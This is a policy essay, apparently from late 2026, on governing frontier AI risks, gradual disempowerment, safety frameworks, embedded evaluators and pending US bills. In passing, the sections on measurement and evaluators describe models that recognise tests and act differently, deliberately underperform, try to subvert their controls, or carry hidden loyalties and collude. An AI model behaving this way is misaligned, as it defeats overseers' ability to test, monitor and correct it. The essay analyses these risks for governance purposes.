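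The Defense Department could fairly argue that elected officials, not a private company, should decide how a democracy defends itself. That argument is persuasive for ordinary military decisions but much less so for systems that officials could use to stay in power after losing an election. A law requiring military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders would address both concerns better than a supplier's contract, because the company would not have to decide national policy alone.

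### Who controls Anthropic?

A company's ownership determines who could stop its leaders. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with a share structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to defeat all other shareholders combined.

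This structure protects Anthropic from an outsider who might buy the company to control its models. Investors who wanted faster profits also could not simply vote out cautious managers. But it concentrates power in a small group that includes the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this control. It ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

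The trust is therefore the main check on the founders. A board with a majority chosen by trustees who own no stock directly could plausibly remove a chief executive who misused the company's models, which is a stronger check than most founder-controlled companies have. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended, so its independence depends partly on who has to agree to an amendment. The trustees also need to know what is happening inside the company. Anthropic promises them regular briefings on its models and their risks, but those briefings come from the managers they may have to restrain.

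## Is gradual disempowerment covered?

In gradual disempowerment, human influence over the economy, culture and the state slowly shrinks as AI replaces human participation. Unlike in a coup, people could lose control of their society without anyone trying to take it from them. None of the leading companies' frameworks covers this threat, and the EU's rules touch on only parts of it.

### Why institutions serve people

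Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labour, attention and consent, so they can't neglect people entirely. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society that could run without its people.

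Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because firms need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. If AI could do nearly all of those as well, firms that kept human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer decide much. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

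Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that adopted them tended to disappear when those communities failed, which limited the damage. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other developers' models.

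Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need helped push states to educate people and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue rather than taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and ran its offices and army with AI would need its citizens much less. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin. Duvenaud expects that citizens without jobs would have only activism left, and that governments that restricted it might gain an advantage over those that didn't.

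### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to make up for what people lose in the economy, people would depend more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. Similarly, a government with enough power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would have great power over what they read and watch. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of those profits lobbying for more automation.

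The argument rests on five premises:

- AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role.
- Institutions treat people well largely because they need them.
- Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people in charge.
- A loss of influence in one domain makes it harder to defend the others.
- People eventually lose any realistic way to regain their influence.

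Gradual disempowerment does not require a misaligned or hostile model. Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, people could lose influence through the combined effect of many sensible decisions to use AI. Safeguards that keep models obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

The last premise separates disempowerment from ordinary dependence, in which people hand over decisions but can still change the rules or take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it.

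### Could owners, voters and leaders correct course?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that people as a whole would lose control of the economy. It argues that AI systems' human owners would receive the income, and that if the systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The owners would also be the main customers for culture, so they would still influence what AI produced. The likely result would be extreme inequality among people, which is bad but is a different problem from people as a whole losing control. The essay guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though models are aligned are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

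One of the paper's authors replied beneath the essay that legal ownership may not bring control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The British example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it gives little reason to think the holders would fail to notice or resist.

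Living off what they own would also leave people more exposed than living off wages does. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will probably recover, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may not. If nobody could earn a living, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend heavily on governments continuing to protect property and pay benefits.

The essay's other main objection is that people would have time to respond. A coup might succeed before anyone could stop it, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to study the problem, with help from AI. Only a few governments and companies lead the field, and their leaders would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost power themselves. According to the reply, leaders probably don't have this much freedom, because they often serve the interests of the institution they run. For example, a minister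 who refused to automate while other ministries cut costs might lose the job.

The essay also tries to make the best case against its own view. In this scenario, companies could make truthful AI advisers but instead sell AI that flatters users and their political side, because people prefer it. The warnings then never come, or people dismiss them. The essay calls this coherent but unlikely, since many users and the companies' own employees would want accurate advice.

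Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but not the feedback that would slow it. People form opinions about a technology and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it exists.

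Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but resistance does not always succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, which they wouldn't if AI could do the same jobs. People would therefore have the most power to correct course early, when the problem is hardest to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before people have handed over their authority. The objections make permanent disempowerment less likely, but they don't show that it is safe to wait.

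### What 1.5 million conversations can show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or hand their personal decisions to Claude. In some, users asked Claude for every message in a romantic exchange and appeared to send its answers word for word.

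A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret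 following Claude's advice may never tell it.

Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation. This fits the essay's scenario of companies selling flattering AI because people like it. It also suggests that training a model to win users' approval could unintentionally weaken their judgement. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

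The study examines one company's chatbot, one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over governments or markets. Chatbots can harm individual users without any such loss, as when someone follows bad advice in a country whose institutions work well. A country may also stop needing its citizens even if they all use AI wisely. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two problems, which they did not test. If people who leave their value judgements to AI work faster than people who don't, they may outcompete them for jobs, and more of society's work would then reflect values that nobody really chose.

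### Can AI quietly change what people believe?

AI is very persuasive when people agree to argue with it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people and found that AI changed minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It was also nearly three times as good as the canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage seemed to come from giving more information and giving it faster. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

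Some of this influence lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. AI can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. The models substantially raised or lowered belief in it, depending on their instructions, but later corrections undid the rise. Telling a model to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

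*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to the slow influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, and another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

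Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they didn't ask for. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence of strong persuasion outside research studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to the technology.

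This is good evidence against the fear that one chatbot could quietly turn voters on an issue within a few weeks. We can infer much less from it about a company that steered users on many subjects for years. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election, though only if most voters used the same biased chatbot and nothing pushed them the other way. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is also broader than persuasion. It concerns who writes and selects most of what people read, which an experiment that changes only one chatbot can't test.

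### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI focuses most on dangers that meet five criteria. Gradual disempowerment clearly fails one of them, and whether it meets two others depends on how the scenario turns out.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Plausible" | "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area" | Arguably, though the path runs through many capabilities |
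| "Measurable" | Tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | No |
| "Severe" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in the severe version |
| "Net new" | An outcome that nobody could bring about without frontier AI | Probably |
| "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Harms that are "immediately felt", or inevitable because nobody can feasibly remedy them | Not immediate, and irremediable only if people can't correct course |

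The most basic problem is measurement. Two countries could buy the same model, and one could use it to help its officials while the other used it to replace them. No test of the model could distinguish these two uses. Kulveit and colleagues list the distinction between AI that helps people and AI that displaces their influence as an open research question.

The severity requirement excludes the milder version of the scenario, in which citizens no longer govern their country but the economy grows and nobody dies. The harm meets the last criterion only if people cannot repair it, and critics argue that they could. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that they could not, the harm would qualify, but OpenAI might not know this until it was too late for safeguards to help.

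The five criteria are sensible for a company deciding what to test before it releases a model. OpenAI can make its chatbot refuse to help build a weapon, but it can't add a filter to stop a ministry from replacing its staff. OpenAI also lists research categories for dangers that don't meet all five criteria, but gradual disempowerment isn't among them, so the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover it.

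### Do Anthropic, Google and the EU use broader terms?

Anthropic's policy does not cover gradual disempowerment either. Its duties come from a table of thresholds, which has no row for this threat. The nearest row, on automated AI research, measures how fast AI improves, not how much of society depends on it. The policy applies to the most severe harms, including a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which sounds broad enough to include a worldwide loss of human influence. But that phrase only describes the scale of harm that concerns Anthropic, and the milder version of gradual disempowerment could look very stable, with less crime, better public services and a growing economy.

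Google's manipulation threshold, which requires systematic and substantial changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, comes closer to covering one part of the argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot in Kalla and colleagues' experiment was closer to manipulation, but its effect was hardly substantial, whereas the open conversation had a large effect but people could see what the chatbot was doing.

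Google would have to decide how to treat such results, because its threshold sets no numbers. Even a strict threshold would apply only to what one model does to the people who use it. If AI wrote nearly all the news and fiction in a country without deceiving anyone, people could lose much of their influence over culture without any model crossing the threshold. Google's framework partly covers mass manipulation, but it doesn't cover gradual disempowerment as a whole.

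The EU's rules use the broadest terms. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk can include slow harm to society, and the Code of Practice's examples include parts of gradual disempowerment, such as the concentration of power and harm to economic security and democratic processes. But each developer decides whether such a risk is systemic and assesses the risk of its own model, while the harm would come from many models and the choices of the people who use them. The Code's specified risk of losing control doesn't fit well because it concerns people who can't direct or shut down a model. A government might be able to shut down every model it uses and still depend on them. At most, gradual disempowerment is "named only" in the Code.

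### Ten years of automating a government

Suppose an EU country automates most of its public administration between 2027 and 2037. It buys its models from a Californian developer that has signed the Code. The models work well, and the changes are popular because people get faster answers.

| Year | What changes | Which duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Officials use AI to sort cases and draft letters | Before releasing the model in the EU, the developer considers risks to society |
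| 2030 | AI decides most benefit claims, and officials approve its decisions | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses require human oversight of the benefits system |
| 2033 | Ministries stop hiring junior officials | No new duty |
| 2035 | AI drafts most regulations, and ministers choose between its versions | No new duty |
| 2037 | Parliament votes to give benefit decisions back to officials, but too few of them know how to make them | No new duty |

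The Code's duty applies first, and again each time the developer releases a new model. Because releases trigger the duty, it does not become stricter as the ministries lose staff. The developer could also honestly conclude that its model poses no systemic risk, since the government decides how to use the model and could buy a similar one elsewhere.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses do more, because they apply to the benefits system itself. They require that people can understand the system's output and overrule it. Suppose the benefits office decides 10 million cases a year. In 2027 its 20,000 officials handle 500 cases each, which leaves more than three hours per case if they work 1,600 hours a year. By 2037 it has 1,000 officials, who each approve 10,000 decisions a year and have less than ten minutes for each. The office could argue that it still complies, because a person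 can reject any decision. The rules also apply to each system separately, and none requires anyone to add up how much of the government depends on AI.

California's SB 53 would not apply, because its limits cover only single incidents. If wrong decisions cost claimants $150 million a year, the losses would total $1.5 billion over the decade, but no single incident would come close to the law's $1 billion limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have no threshold for these events, and Google's would apply only if a model manipulated people.

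The voters have not lost any formal rights. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this pattern, in which people keep their votes and official authority while real power moves elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to use that judgement later. The country could probably still train new officials over several years, so its citizens are not permanently disempowered. Training them would become harder if the few people who understood the old system retired first, or if other countries gained a strong economic advantage from their automated governments.

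Parliament could have set a trigger much earlier. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, how large a role AI plays in making policy and how complex legislation has become. A more direct measure would be a yearly exercise in which officials run part of the benefits system without AI. If they failed, the ministry would have to train more staff before it automated anything else. An AI developer could not make this promise for the ministry, because developers don't decide how many officials the ministry employs.

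## Why do these risks remain hard to govern, and would current proposals help?

In the example of the automated government, for ten years nobody was responsible for noticing that officials were losing their skills. The other threat models have gaps too, and five obstacles help explain why these persist even though many people in the industry acknowledge them. A company that adopts safeguards alone bears costs that its competitors don't, and some harms result from the actions of many parties. Developers and regulators have no agreed measurements to act on, and outsiders depend on the companies for information. The people who would enforce a rule may be the ones it needs to restrain.

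### Safeguards cost the company that adopts them alone

Suppose two developers could each spend three more months securing a new model before releasing it. If both wait, each loses $300 million in sales but values the lower chance of a disaster at $500 million, so each comes out $200 million ahead. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion as customers move to its competitor, which gains $1 billion. Each developer does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both end up with weaker security than they would have chosen together.

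This pressure matters most for theft, because the higher levels of security are expensive and slow to build. It also discourages internal monitoring, which adds to computing costs. In gradual disempowerment, the same pressure applies to every employer and government that could save money by replacing people.

Anthropic has made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

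- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
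- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the most dangerous situation. One careless company is enough to cancel the second commitment. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. The first commitment requires a clear lead, and leads are short. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier.

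OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead starts with firm requirements, which OpenAI may loosen if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

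The two approaches differ most when the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be. OpenAI's version is better designed for this case because its safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay may never begin. But staying more protective than a careless developer requires little if that developer does almost nothing, and OpenAI judges for itself how much the overall risk would rise. Anthropic also has a useful check that OpenAI lacks, which is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

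The obvious alternative is a rule that binds every developer. In the example, a law that made both developers wait would leave each of them $200 million better off. Anthropic's policy says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, decided which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judged whether the arguments were good enough. Common rules would work particularly well against weight theft, because RAND's levels already describe what better security involves.

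Common rules have two serious drawbacks. If a regulator chooses the wrong safeguard, every company has to adopt it, whereas companies with separate policies might find a better one. National rules also stop at the border. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argues that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing its race with China. That is plausible for a modest requirement such as outside testing, but much less certain for a long delay. Anthropic's policy asks countries to harmonise their rules, including the evidence they expect, so that none weakens its rules to compete.

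### Some harms have no single author

Two developers built the trading agents that caused a blackout, and two electricity producers used them. Each of the four companies could say that its own part was harmless. Gradual disempowerment would involve thousands of decisions that could be defended in the same way. Rules based on whether a particular model is dangerous are poorly suited to either case.

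One proposal is to regulate companies rather than models. A law could cover all the AI activities of any developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would not have to decide whether an internal model had changed enough to count as a new one, and the company could not avoid its duties by spreading the work across many smaller models. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach by using a revenue threshold, but it still depends on how much computing power went into training a model.

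Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason to look at the whole company. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether monitors cover every place where staff use the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* showed that outsiders can assess such risks. METR examined the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

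A law requiring such assessments would address internal deployment and collusion between copies of one company's models. It could have made OpenAI show, before the July test, that its agents were isolated from one another. It would do little about the blackout, because both developers could have excellent internal procedures and still never test their agents together.

Both developers could be held liable after the event. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The families of the patients who died could then more easily show that the developers owed them a duty, but they would still have to prove that someone had been careless.

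Strict liability would remove that last step by making a company pay for harm its agents cause, however careful it was. The law would also need a rule for dividing the damages. The two producers' cuts were equal, and neither would have caused the blackout alone, so each side could pay half. But developers would pay for accidents they could not have foreseen, and might keep useful products off the market. A small company might also go bankrupt before paying the victims, unless the law required insurance.

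Neither proposal fits gradual disempowerment well. A court needs a claimant with a definite injury. A citizen whose government no longer depends on her taxes may have lost some of her influence, but a judge could not easily value that loss in damages. Regulating developers would miss most of the relevant decisions, because employers and ministries make them. A rule requiring each ministry to keep enough trained staff to work without AI would fit better, though the ministries that saved the most from automation would have the strongest reasons to ask for exemptions.

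### Nobody agrees on what to measure

A commitment needs an event or number to trigger it. For internal deployment, the most important number is how much AI speeds up a company's research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, but its most concrete tests no longer measure improvements in its models, so the company has to estimate the speedup.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

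Anthropic's outside reviews and its promises to delay depend on whether it thinks it has reached 2, even though 1.97 and 2 are the same for practical purposes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

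Better tests may not settle such questions, because models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if it results from the model recognising the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This weakens tests for misalignment, hidden loyalties and collusion, where the danger is that a model behaves differently when nobody is checking.

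A sensible response is to take precautions when a model's abilities are uncertain. OpenAI's framework suggests that if a model deliberately does badly on tests, the company could assume the model is as capable as it might plausibly be. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for milder precautions. A developer could combine the two ideas, for example by strengthening monitoring once a model scores above 90% on the company's hardest test of research skill, and keeping the stronger monitoring in place until the company has a harder test. Some harmless models would trigger the precautions, but that is acceptable if the precautions are mild.

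Testing a model can't show how much influence people still have over their society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in making policy, but labour's share of national income would be easier to track because statisticians already calculate it. If a law required a public inquiry once that share fell from about 60% to 50%, and it fell by one point a year, the inquiry would begin after ten years, when many employers might already find it hard to go back to relying on human workers. The share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and the figure doesn't show who should act, so it could justify an inquiry but is too crude to trigger a specific safeguard.

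### Outsiders depend on the company for information

SB 53's incident reports, Anthropic's Risk Reports and most outside tests begin with information a company has chosen or agreed to share. This affects every threat model except perhaps gradual disempowerment, where much of the evidence is already public. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving an outside team continuing, "employee-like" access to its work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

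The arrangements that followed differ considerably, and both differ from the audits that the White House accord requires.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | The accord's auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | Companies must hire them by 31 December |
| Size and length | Six staff | Apollo Research has six staff for four months, and Transluce has six weeks | Not specified |
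| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Whatever each agreed assessment needs | Not specified |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | None required |
| Explaining the limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Not specified |

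Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. METR's wide access is valuable because the most important problem may be one nobody thought to put in a contract. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

Each of OpenAI's four assessors has a defined subject. METR will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo Research will check four claims, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study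 the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. This seems right. The assessments may be excellent within their limits, but a team that can look only in agreed areas is less likely to find a problem the company has overlooked or wants to hide.

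Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off the monitors for a weekend. Apollo Research can report this if it can verify it from the logs. Otherwise, OpenAI can decline to confirm the account, and Apollo Research can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents assessors from publishing rumours, but it could also prevent them from reporting a plot by the company's leaders, where a frightened employee's account might be the only evidence.

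*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke one of its own promises, because it would mainly protect the company.

Anthropic's terms have already been tested. Three weeks after the company announced METR's new access, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to do AI research could bring about the danger METR was assessing. METR was allowed to disclose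 the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several possible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, which makes its independence important. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

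METR's recent reports weaken the first of these objections. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have criticised the company's case for low risk so sharply, or suggested that its models might already have crossed a threshold. The other two objections are stronger, because six people can't follow everything that happens at a large company, and they are there because Anthropic invited them.

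Access also achieves little if the company can ignore the results, a risk that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns about. If Apollo Research found that OpenAI's models had repeatedly tried to subvert their controls, the published terms would not require OpenAI to stop using them. Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank takes its examiners seriously largely because a regulator can punish it. A law could give evaluators the same backing by requiring a company to suspend a model's most dangerous uses when an evaluator disproves one of its main safety claims, while allowing the company a quick appeal to a regulator.

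### The enforcers may be the danger

A rule against using AI to seize power has to work even if the chief executive or the head of state wants to break it. Internal deployment poses the same difficulty because the people who decide whether a model needs more oversight are often those who would gain most from using it. Ministers who automate their own departments may be in a similar position.

Inside a company, the usual remedy is to divide control so that nobody can take a dangerous step alone. Anthropic does some of this. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and must get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers. A leader who wanted a report to hide a known danger would need many people to stay silent. But these measures work only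 if the danger gets into the report, and someone planting a secret loyalty in a model would keep it out.

A stronger version would divide control over the models themselves. A company could require three approvals before anyone changed how it trains its most capable model, including one from an outsider the chief executive could not dismiss. This would slow down ordinary work, and each additional person with access could leak or steal something. These drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits for routine changes, but the requirement seems justified for models that could run a military network or train their own successors.

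Public oversight can restrain a company's leaders, but it also gives the government more power over the technology. The Senate negotiators' draft would let federal officials block unsafe models. An honest government could use that power to stop a model with a hidden loyalty, but a president planning to stay in office illegally could use it against any developer that refused to help. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in February showed that this risk is plausible. Requiring officials to give written reasons and courts to review their decisions quickly would make the power safer.

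The draft would also override state AI laws. Companies would benefit from having one set of rules instead of several, but California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president, would lose the power to act. Congress could keep that independent check by setting minimum national standards and letting states go further.

### Where the federal bills stand

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Three proposals from September 2026 deal most directly with catastrophic risk.

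| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Require safety testing before companies release new models | Blocked by one senator's objection on 29 September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care, let officials block unsafe models, override state AI laws | Under negotiation in mid-September |
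| Senator Sanders's bill | Permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September |

Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). His objection is little evidence of how a majority would vote. Warner promised to continue, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

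*Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) describes the bill as requiring tests before release. These tests would help against customers who misuse a public model, but they come late for the five threat models here. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model that its developer never planned to release might avoid the tests altogether.

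Warner has also proposed an AI Safety Board. A permanent board could do more than a single round of tests if it could inspect internal models and order changes. It could also receive reports of stolen weights and ask competing developers to test their agents together, which no company can arrange alone. Whether it could restrain a president would depend largely on who appointed its members and who could remove them.

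The negotiators' draft seemed to have the widest support. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The bill's power to block models would be the strongest in any American law on frontier AI. That power would help with internal deployment only if it also let officials stop a company from using its own models.

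The Sanders bill goes furthest, as it would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An effective ban could prevent several of the worst outcomes, but officials would need a way to recognise superintelligence before a company built it. The ban might also fail to prevent gradual disempowerment, since AI could replace most workers without being superhuman at everything. The department would answer to the president, so it would be a weak safeguard against a president who wanted to use AI to seize power.

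### The case for narrow commitments

Companies have good reasons to keep their safety frameworks narrow. Staff can test against a few precise thresholds, and outsiders can hold the company to them. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is the best example, because Astra reached it and the company paused. If the same document had also included promises to protect democracy and preserve meaningful work, it would have been hard to show that OpenAI had broken them, and therefore hard to enforce them.

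Each threat model added to a framework would also take time from the researchers who assess the existing ones. Anthropic once required a full assessment of its models every three months, then changed the interval to six because the shorter one forced teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

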